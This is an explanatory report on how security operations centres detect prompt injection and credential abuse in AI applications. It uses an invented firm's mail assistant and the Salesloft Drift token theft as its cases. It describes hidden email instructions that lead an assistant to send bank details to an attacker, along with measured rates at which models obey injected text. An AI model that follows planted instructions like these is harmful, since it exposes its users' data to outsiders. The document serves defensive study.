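# Prompt Injection and Credential Abuse in AI Applications: Detection and Response in Security Operations Centres

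## What a security operations centre does and what AI applications add to its work

Prompt injection and credential abuse are two ways to attack an organisation through the AI applications it uses. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a language model will read it, and the model follows the text as if it came from someone authorised to instruct it. In credential abuse, someone uses a valid password, key or token for a purpose its owner did not authorise. Both matter more now that companies connect language models to their mail, files and customer records and give the models credentials to act there. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's logs and alerts, investigates them and responds to attacks, is mostly responsible for detecting and stopping such attacks.

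A security operations centre (SOC) is responsible for limiting the damage from attacks that have got past an organisation's preventive controls, according to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *To SOC or not to SOC?*, by the NCSC architect David S, lists the usual members: analysts who work through alerts, engineers who run the tooling, some management, and sometimes people who study attackers. Some companies outsource the service, but outside analysts know less about how the company's systems normally behave.

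### One alert, from log to closure

The example from here on is Brennick Freight, an invented haulage firm with 400 employees and a six-person SOC. One afternoon, an IT employee uses certutil, a Windows program for handling certificates, to convert a file into base64, an encoding that turns any file into printable characters. The employee's laptop writes a log record with the program's path, the command line, the user and the time. The record goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. Each source has its own format, so setting up a SIEM includes translating the logs into common terms. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of two logs that label the same network address "src_ip" and "sourceAddress".

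*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) describes a detection rule as a pattern over the fields of a log record, which the system checks against every incoming record. The paper reproduces a rule written in Sigma, a format for sharing rules between SIEM products. The rule matches when the program is certutil and the command line contains the encode option. Attackers use that option to disguise files before taking them out of a network. Administrators also use it for routine work, and the rule's author added a note that legitimate use will trigger the rule.

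The match puts an alert in the SOC's queue, and an analyst begins triage. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) defines triage as deciding whether an alert is justified, and so deserves further investigation, or is a false positive set off by harmless activity. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier 1 analysts usually do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attackers. Passing an alert to more senior staff is called escalation, and SOCs typically keep a playbook, a written procedure for when and how to do it.

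Brennick's analyst looks up the user, finds that the encoded file was a certificate being sent to a supplier, confirms this by phone and closes the alert with a one-line reason. If the file had been a customer list and the network log had shown an upload to an unfamiliar address a minute later, the analyst would have escalated the alert. The SOC would then have isolated the laptop, suspended the account and looked for what else the intruder had accessed.

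If the same harmless alert comes back every week, somebody will add an exclusion, a line that stops the rule from matching in that circumstance. Each exclusion is usually sensible, but few people revisit one. Dhananjeyan and U examined nine years of changes to the main public collection of Sigma rules and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Some are also easy to exploit. Of the exclusions that refer to a file path, 64.1% would cover any program with the right filename, whichever user ran it.

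### Why most alerts are false

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. It is low in most SOCs, mainly because attacks are so rare that even a good rule flags mostly harmless events. Suppose a rule checks a million records a day, ten of which belong to an attack. The rule flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags only one harmless record in a thousand. It produces about 1,000 false alerts and nine true ones, a precision of 0.9%. Cutting the false alerts tenfold would raise precision to about 8%.

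*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, provides the best public measurement. It analyses 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them were related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, so the system's precision depends heavily on whether a failed attempt counts as a true positive. Another 49% were what the paper calls benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched the event it was written for but the event had a legitimate business explanation. The paper reserves "false positive" for cases where a tool mistakes harmless activity for an attack, but benign triggers are also false positives in the wider sense, and an analyst still has to clear them. The centre lets outside researchers connect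 from anywhere in the world, so a firm like Brennick should not expect the same proportions. Four of the eleven successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts.

SOCs cope partly by ranking alerts. In risk-based alerting, a weak alert adds to a score for the machine or user concerned instead of going to an analyst by itself, and several different weak alerts close together raise the score. Uetz and colleagues tested five simple scoring ideas of this kind on eight sets of alerts. They measured how often a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the rule's severity label. Four of the five environments behind the data were testbeds, so the figure for a live company is less certain.

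Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that analysts whose managers measure how fast they close tickets will tend to dismiss alerts as false positives without investigating them properly.

### How an AI application works

An AI application is software that sends text to a language model and uses the answer. Many only display the model's reply to a customer's question. An agent is an AI application in which the model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Brennick has bought an agent, a mail assistant that can read an employee's inbox, search the firm's shared files and send mail.

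The model inside the assistant only takes in text and returns text. Everything else is the work of ordinary software around it, and the cycle runs in this order:

1. **Instructions.** The software starts with text from the developer, which describes the assistant's job, its rules and the tools available.
2. **User request.** Ruth Calder, an accounts clerk, types that she wants the payment terms for a tyre supplier sent to its depot manager.
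3. **Retrieved content.** The software may add material that bears on the request, such as recent messages from the supplier or notes from earlier sessions.
4. **Model output.** The model receives all of this and returns text, which is either an answer for Ruth or a tool call.
5. **Tool call.** A tool call is a request that the surrounding software do something, here to search the shared files for the supplier's name. The software runs the search with a credential that it holds.
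6. **Tool result.** The search returns two contracts, and the software adds their text to what the model has already received.
7. **Next step.** The model receives the enlarged text and returns another tool call, this time to send a mail. The cycle repeats until the model returns a plain answer.

The model's context is all the text it receives at one step, which here consists of the developer's instructions, Ruth's request, the contracts and the search results. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar workflow in eight stages and note that real products use different subsets of these stages, often with loops in the middle. The steps can also vary between runs of the same request. The model may search once in one run and three times in another, and it may word its searches differently.

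The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An application that supports MCP can get a list of tools from any MCP server, such as one that provides access to a database or file store, and call those tools without custom code for each connection.

### The credentials an AI application holds

An AI integration is the standing connection between an AI application and another system, together with the credential that lets the application act there. For example, an application needs a credential to access an inbox on a mail service.

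The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that identifies an application or a customer to a service and usually works until somebody replaces it. The application that runs Brennick's assistant has one for the language model. A service account belongs to an application instead of a person. Google offers service accounts for exchanges between servers that involve no user and require nobody's consent. Neither API keys nor service accounts suit a mail assistant that works on one person's inbox, so most large services use OAuth for this, a standard that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password.

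Before OAuth, an application that needed access to someone's mail had to store that person's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a working draft meant to replace the 2012 version of the standard, lists the problems with this. The application got access to everything. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too, and a break-in at any application exposed the password itself. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a limited permission. The token's scope lists what it permits, such as reading mail but not deleting it. Access tokens expire quickly, so the application may also receive a refresh token, which it can use only to obtain new access tokens.

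Ruth set up her assistant in March, in about a minute:

1. She clicked a button to connect her mailbox. The assistant sent her browser to the authorization server, the system that handles sign-in for Brennick's mail and files, along with the scopes it wanted: read mail, read shared files, send mail, and continue working while she is away.
2. The authorization server asked for her password and then for a code from her phone. This second proof of identity is multi-factor authentication. The assistant received neither the password nor the code.
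3. A consent screen showed the assistant's name and the permissions it wanted, and Ruth approved them.
4. The authorization server sent her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary credential that is good only for the next step.
5. The assistant's own server presented this code, together with a secret that proves which application it is, and received an access token and a refresh token in exchange.
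6. The assistant stored the refresh token. It now attaches the access token to every request it makes, and the mail service checks the token and its scope before answering.

The approval also leaves a trace for the SOC. Datadog Security Labs show that the audit log in Microsoft's directory service records the application, the user who consented and the permissions granted.

From then on, Ruth doesn't have to enter the code from her phone. When the access token expires, the assistant's server sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token back. No browser is open during this exchange and Ruth may not be at work, so she can't be prompted. The refresh token takes the place of the sign-in she completed in March. According to Microsoft, the user has to pass multi-factor authentication when each application requests its refresh token.

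How long this lasts depends on the provider. Microsoft gives most refresh tokens a default life of 90 days and issues a new one at every use, so an assistant that works daily can keep its access indefinitely unless someone revokes it or a policy ends it sooner. If an application runs on a server and holds its own secret, its refresh token stays valid even after the user changes their password. Access tokens expire much sooner. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps them to the default of one hour because, with an eight-hour token, the department could not end a compromised session until the eight hours had passed.

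Administrators of Google's cloud platform can choose stricter settings that require users to sign in again after a set period of one to 24 hours. Applications that depend on those users' tokens then stop working until the users sign in again, which is a serious drawback for an assistant valued for working unattended.

### An ordinary day at Brennick

At seven in the morning, before Ruth is up, the assistant renews its access token, reads the 31 messages that arrived overnight and prepares a summary. At twenty past nine she asks about the firm's payment terms with a tyre supplier, and it searches the shared files, opens two contracts and answers. Just before noon a customer wants proof of a delivery. Ruth asks the assistant to deal with it, and it finds the signed note in the shared files and emails it to the customer's address. Brennick has not switched on a confirmation step, so emails are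 sent as soon as the model makes the tool call. At half past four she asks it to chase everyone who has not confirmed Thursday's deliveries. It reads 19 conversations and sends six emails from her address in under a minute.

None of the day's activity should raise an alert, even though it includes access to a mailbox while its owner was asleep, a company document sent to an outside address, and a burst of emails sent faster than anyone can type.

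SOCs have long dealt with software that acts automatically. A backup program reads every file on a server each night, and an analyst can write down in advance what it will do because its code fixes its behaviour. An AI assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, and its behaviour depends on the words in its context, some of which can come from people outside the firm. Zhang and colleagues argue that, as a result, threats to applications built on language models often show only in context and in forms that standard measures do not capture well, whereas faults in conventional software tend to have explicit symptoms and well-defined signatures.

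The assistant also acts under a person's name. When analysts cannot tell whether an action was legitimate, they would naturally ask the account's owner, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises that security teams should have the authority to do so. If Brennick's SOC asks Ruth about one of the six mails from that afternoon, she can truthfully say that she did not write it and has never seen it, even if it is what she asked the assistant for.

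## What prompt injection is and how it works

A prompt injection is untrusted text in a model's context that the model follows as if it were an instruction from someone entitled to give one. Suppose a supplier sends Ruth Calder at Brennick an email with a line asking AI assistants to forward her recent invoices to an outside address. The supplier is allowed to email Ruth but has no authority over her assistant. The line is a prompt injection if the assistant forwards the invoices and only an attempt if the assistant ignores it, though researchers often use the same term for both.

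This would be an indirect prompt injection, because it arrives in content the application reads, such as a web page, an email or a log line. In a direct prompt injection, the application's own user types the text, for example to talk a shop's chatbot out of its pricing rules. Direct injection would be fairly pointless at Brennick. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mail assistant has the same access as its user, who therefore gains nothing by tricking it. The difference also affects whom a SOC should investigate, because the user named in the log is the attacker in a direct injection but usually the victim in an indirect one.

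### Origin of the idea

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task if the text contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 still followed the instruction in the text after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the technique in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and argued that it was a security problem because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Later that week, a recruitment start-up launched a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon used prompt injection to make it threaten to overthrow the president.

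In these examples the attacker dealt with the model directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* to describe attacks on other people's applications. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The paper lists other ways to deliver an injection, including emails, public code that a programming assistant imports, and documents in a company's file store. An attacker can also put the text on a website and wait for someone to copy it into a chatbot. This route is hard to classify because the user enters text that someone else wrote.

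### The mechanism, step by step

An indirect injection against Brennick might go like this:

1. An attacker sends Ruth an email that looks like a tyre supplier's monthly statement. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, a paragraph asks any AI assistant to find the firm's supplier bank details and mail them to a certain address.
2. At seven the next morning, the assistant retrieves the overnight mail to prepare Ruth's summary. Ruth does not have to open the message.
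3. The software converts the message to plain text, which removes the white colouring, and adds it to the context after the developer's instructions and the request for a summary. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that it processes. Developers can mark where the outside content begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too.
4. The model predicts its output from the whole sequence. Developers train models to give their instructions priority over anything in the retrieved content, and usually this works and Ruth just gets her summary. This time the model returns a tool call to search the shared files for bank details.
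5. The software runs the search with its own valid credential, because nothing in the tool call shows whose words led to it. The results enter the context, and the model's next tool call sends them to the attacker.

The attacker needs no malware or stolen password, and the assistant routinely performs every operation in the sequence. But all five steps have to succeed, so a defender can intervene at several points. Filters scan for the injected text before it reaches the model, training makes the model less likely to follow it, and tool restrictions limit what the model can do if it does follow it.

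### How it differs from similar attacks

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of one of its models, defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to obtain harmful help by getting around a model's training to refuse. A typical jailbreaker wants something the model should give nobody, such as instructions for a weapon. An injected instruction may be for something ordinary, like sending an email, but it comes from someone who shouldn't be directing the model. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests could therefore still be easy to inject. The techniques do overlap, as Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* when they searched the web for planted instructions and saw jailbreak-style wording in 43% of them.

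In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data used to train a model, and the damage stays in the model. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and stops working once the text leaves the context, unless the application has saved the text in a memory that it reads again later. Greshake and colleagues note that prompt injection also takes less skill and almost no knowledge of the model. Some writers also use "poisoning" for planting documents in a company's document store. This is indirect prompt injection if the documents contain instructions that the model follows, but not if they only misinform the model with false facts.

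Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that uses SQL, the standard language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a username, into a template. An attacker can then enter a fragment of SQL instead of a username, and the database will run it, perhaps deleting a table. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the entry to the database separately, so the database treats the entry as a value whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a similar feature in language models but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

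An authorised user can misuse an assistant without prompt injection. If Ruth tells the assistant to send the customer list to her private address, the instruction comes from someone entitled to use the assistant. She is abusing her own access, so the SOC has an insider case to investigate.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Some job applicants hide text in a CV instructing the employer's AI system to approve the application. This is a standard example of indirect injection, used in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C. An applicant is entitled to supply evidence for a decision but not to dictate it. Hiding the text makes the intention plain, but the same instruction in visible text would also be an injection if the system followed it.

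Notices to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, are a less clear case. A site owner may object to the reuse of a page, and a notice saying so gives the crawler's operator information to act on. Many sites publish such preferences in a file called robots.txt. Some notices also include an instruction for the model to drop its task and output a fixed message. The owner has no authority over another company's model, so such an instruction is an injection if the model follows it, even though its purpose is defensive. Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 instructions meant to protect personal information or copyright. Another 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Brennick's assistant could read one of these instructions and behave oddly even though nobody had attacked the firm.

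Companies also write text to win favourable summaries from AI search tools. Some of this text only makes a claim, such as a manufacturer calling its tyres the best in Europe. A model that repeats the claim accepts it too readily but isn't following an instruction. Text telling models to write only positive reviews is an instruction. One site in the study had 540 pages with text that called each page the authoritative source on its subject and told models to trust no other. Telling models to distrust other sources is clearly an instruction, but the claim to authority may not be, because a model might behave the same way whether it believed the claim or followed it as an instruction.

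A news article about prompt injection may quote a real example without its author meaning to instruct any model. Khodayari and colleagues left such pages out of their count. A model might still obey the quotation, and it would then be following untrusted text as an instruction. Under the definition used here, that is a prompt injection even though there is no attacker. This definition suits a SOC because analysts can often establish what an assistant did but can only guess what the author of a web page intended.

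### Instructions that are present, obeyed or harmful

A planted instruction has no effect unless a model obeys it, and even then it may not cause harm. Khodayari and colleagues provide good evidence on how many such instructions are on the public web and some evidence on how often models obey them.

Researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected systems. They found 31,206 matches in total and, after a partly automated and partly manual review, confirmed 15,387 as instructions to a model. Only 43% of the Common Crawl matches passed the review. Many of the others came from tutorials, documentation, source code and news.

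The confirmed instances in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched. This is a lower limit because the method misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. It also leaves out private mailboxes, which matter more to Brennick than the public web does.

Site operators had placed 81% of the instances found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material supplied by outsiders, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other posts by users. Across all sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances. About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as the headers a server sends with it. Most of the Common Crawl pages had archived copies from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

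More than half of the instructions were requests for useless output, and the most common template, with 3,504 instances, was a request for random numbers. Only 13 instances were meant to extract secrets or an application's hidden instructions. Another 157 contained commands that could do damage if an agent ran them, such as ones to delete database tables.

To measure how often models follow injected instructions, the researchers took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text (8% among small models) and between 0.2% and 1.1% for the three forms that kept the page's structure. The researchers' explanation is that a model can tell from the structure that an instruction was hidden,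 whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. Brennick's assistant loses the same clue when its software strips the white colouring from an email.

Errors also explain part of the difference. Pages with all their code are long, and some models failed to process them, so 20% of the trials with HTML and 26% of those with the server's raw response ended in errors. The fairest comparison with plain text is probably a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, because its error rate was only 3.5%. Models obeyed 1.1% of the time with the snapshot, still well below the figure for plain text.

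Noticing an injection didn't always protect a model either. In six trials the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

The trials can't show how often following injected instructions leads to harm, because the models had no tools and could only write summaries. A summary full of random numbers is a nuisance, but an agent that can send mail could do much more damage by following a different instruction once.

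### The argument that the risk will remain

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. The argument has five steps:

1. A database handles commands and data in different ways. A command is something the database does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.
2. This difference allows developers to enforce a boundary. With a parameterised query, the database can never interpret a visitor's entry as a command.
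3. A language model has no such difference inside it. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote the text.
4. There is therefore no boundary that an equivalent of the parameterised query could enforce. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark outside content as data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
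5. Some risk of injection therefore remains, and an organisation that cannot tolerate it should consider not using a language model for that purpose.

The argument depends most on the third step. Training teaches models to treat instructions differently according to their source, and the best models now resist the great majority of attacks in tests. This arguably separates data from instructions, but only as a learned tendency that can fail on wording unlike anything in training, whereas a parameterised query works for every possible entry. David C claims only that there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never exist. The argument is about current models and would not rule out a future architecture with a real boundary between data and instructions.

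David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to assume that an attacker who controls the text could use any tool the model can call, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. The article quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Brennick's assistant could not search the firm's files while handling a stranger's email.

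### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Even if nobody can secure the model, a developer may be able to secure the application around it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and they ask what more limited agents could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs, each of which gives up some flexibility.

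The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. Text in a file or email can't influence the model because the model never reads it. For the same reason, the assistant can't summarise Ruth's mail, which is a main reason to have an assistant.

A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside content. If Ruth asks it to find a supplier's payment terms and email them to the depot manager, the plan contains one search and one email. An injection in a contract cannot add a second search, but it can still change the wording of the email, and possibly the recipient if the plan leaves that open. The design suits tasks with predictable steps and works less well when the next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, a request to chase everyone who has not confirmed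 a delivery needs a plan that can handle an unknown number of recipients.

Two other designs divide the work between separate copies of a model. In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. It stores its answer under a label, and the privileged model can pass the label to a tool without seeing the contents. The map-reduce design gives each document to its own isolated model, which may return only a simple answer such as yes or no. An injection in one document can get that document misclassified but cannot affect the others.

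Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, developed a more elaborate version in 2025. Their agent writes a short program for the whole task, and ordinary software runs it, calling tools and quarantined models where the program specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this code-then-execute. Like a fixed plan, it prevents untrusted text from adding actions but not from corrupting the contents of an email. The last design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, context minimisation, removes the user's request from the context once the agent has acted on it, so the request cannot also influence the final answer. This mainly helps against direct injection.

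How much usefulness is lost depends on the application. For a mail and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a fixed plan or a quarantined model would reduce usefulness only slightly in most uses, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what an incoming email contains. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If the model isn't allowed to see the results of its queries, it can't check them against the question or try a better query. These are judgements about designs on paper, so a company would have to test them on its own tasks.

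Asking the user to approve each important action keeps the agent flexible but relies on the user's attention. Ruth would probably notice an email to a strange address, but she might miss data hidden in a normal reply as invisible characters. After approving dozens of harmless emails, she might also stop reading them closely.

This is consistent with the NCSC's argument, since David C cites both the Debenedetti and the Beurer-Kellner papers and recommends limits of this kind. With these designs, the remaining risk can be much smaller than one would expect from a list of the model's tools. With a fixed plan, the fake tyre statement could not make Brennick's assistant search for bank details, but it could still put a false payment date in Ruth's morning summary.

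### How often attacks succeed against current models

Developers now publish the results of injection tests in their system cards. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. OpenAI also had the security firm Gray Swan test GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected attacks involving coding, tools and computer use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol. The table gives OpenAI's resistance scores converted to rates of successful attack. It also includes Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, because VentureBeat gives that model's results for different settings and numbers of attempts.

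| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's October test | not stated | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, safeguards on | up to 15 | 8.5% |
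| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests they share. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, so the newest models may do better still.

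An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If someone sends Brennick's assistant 100 different injections, each with an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 19%. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it is about 95%. These figures are probably too high because real attempts aren't independent. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a 17.8% chance per attempt would give an attacker a 98% chance of success within 20 independent attempts, but the success rate reached only 78.6% after 200. Injections seem to fail almost every time on some tasks and succeed within a few attempts on others.

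OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it, so the 0.21% may understate how often attackers using other methods succeed. Gray Swan's result is more informative on this point because its attacks came from outside OpenAI. However, those attacks dated from the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, and a determined attacker would try new wording against the model the target uses.

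A model's attack success rate also doesn't account for the application around it. Brennick's assistant can search shared files and send mail without confirmation, so one successful injection could expose a lot of data. In an application that only displays summaries, the same model could mislead Ruth but could not send anything to an attacker. The rates also cover only attacks that reach the model, so Brennick would need to know how many of its incoming emails contain an injection, a number no system card can provide.

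## How credentials are abused through AI integrations

A prompt injection makes Brennick's assistant misuse a credential it already holds. An attacker who obtains the credential itself can send requests to the mail service or the file store without going through the model. Credential abuse through an AI integration takes four main forms, which differ in who held the credential and how the attacker obtained it.

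| Form | What the attacker obtains | What it opens | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from an AI vendor | Tokens or keys that the vendor stores for its customers | The connected system of every customer whose token the vendor held | The connected system's logs, under the vendor's name |
| Consent phishing | A new token, issued to the attacker's own application | Whatever the deceived user approved | A consent record, then activity by an unfamiliar application |
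| Leaked secrets | Keys and passwords left in agent settings, code or chat histories | The system each key belongs to | That system's logs, and often nothing where the key leaked |
| Theft of AI service keys | A key to a model provider | Use of the models at the victim's expense | The provider's usage records and the bill |

Real incidents often combine these methods. An attacker may steal a token from a vendor, use it to read a customer's files and find more keys in them.

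### How it differs from ordinary account takeover

Suppose an attacker tricks Ruth Calder into typing her password and phone code into a fake sign-in page, then signs in as her. The authorization server logs a sign-in from an unfamiliar device and IP address, which SOCs have years of practice spotting. An analyst phones Ruth, who says she wasn't signing in at the time. The SOC resets her password and ends her open sessions, which probably shuts the attacker out.

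The attacker could instead copy the assistant's tokens from its vendor's servers and use them without a new sign-in, password or code. The mail service would log the attacker's requests as coming from the assistant on Ruth's behalf, like the ones it logs every morning. Ruth couldn't say whether the requests were legitimate, and resetting her password might not cancel the assistant's refresh token. Wes (2026), in *[DEEP RESEARCH] The account stealing your data may not be human*, warns that many investigations still focus on the human login and can leave the delegated access working. Wes advises investigators to trace who granted the access, which application received it and what data it accessed.

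An attacker who wants lasting access normally needs both a refresh token and the application's own secret. An intruder in the vendor's systems may find both in the same place, possibly for every customer.

### The Salesloft Drift campaign

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and collect sales leads. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025 an attacker that Google tracks as UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to export data from a large number of Salesforce customers. The main account is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

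The intrusion had started months earlier. Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and took customers' tokens from there. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either environment. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft was enough to reach the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

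The exports ran from 8 August, or possibly earlier, until at least 18 August. Larsen and colleagues reproduce some of the queries. The attacker first counted the Salesforce records for accounts, opportunities (possible sales), users and cases. Another query fetched the names, job titles and contact details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and another fetched up to 10,000 cases.

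Cases are mostly support tickets, and customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into them. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted these credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. The search ran on the attacker's own servers, so it would not appear in any victim's logs. When the campaign became public in late August, Mandiant had found no use of the stolen credentials in its investigations.

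Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published an unusually detailed log of the attack. It had used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the attacker did in Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the Drift integration's credential and, one second later, listed every type of object |
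| 13th, 19:33 | Logged in again, requested the structure of the case records and ran a first broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, examined how staff handle cases and checked how many requests the system allows |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the cases |
| 17th, 11:11:23 | Logged in from a new address |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the cases with Salesforce's bulk export feature |
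| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The attacker prepared for more than four days, then stole the data in less than four minutes. An alert on the export would almost certainly have come too late to stop it, but an alert on the first login would have given Cloudflare several days to respond.

Deleting the job removed the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the export from other logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the attacker deleted query jobs without affecting the logs, and told other victims to check their logs. Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs can show unusual activity by the account that Drift used, and UniqueQuery events record the queries themselves.

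Cloudflare then searched the stolen text for secrets, as the attacker presumably had, and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. On 9 August, three days before the first login, the attacker had tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, with a program that scans for secrets and checks whether they work. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from but suggests that it could have been in data stolen from another Drift customer, which would mean that the attacker was trying to use credentials found in stolen data.

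### Why each request looked valid to Salesforce

When a program sends Salesforce a request with an OAuth token, Salesforce checks whether the token is genuine and current and whether it permits the request. The attacker's requests passed both checks because Salesforce had issued the tokens, nobody had yet revoked them, and the customers had given Drift permission to read the records. An ordinary OAuth token also works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use Drift's token from another server unless the service adds a restriction, such as a list of permitted network addresses.

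The individual requests weren't unusual either. A reporting tool might count records every hour. Many integrations use bulk export, a standard feature, to copy data, and a program might well delete finished jobs to clean up. Salesforce said that the cause was a compromise of the application's connection, not a vulnerability in its core platform. This seems right as a description of the software, but it also means that Salesforce had no flaw to patch.

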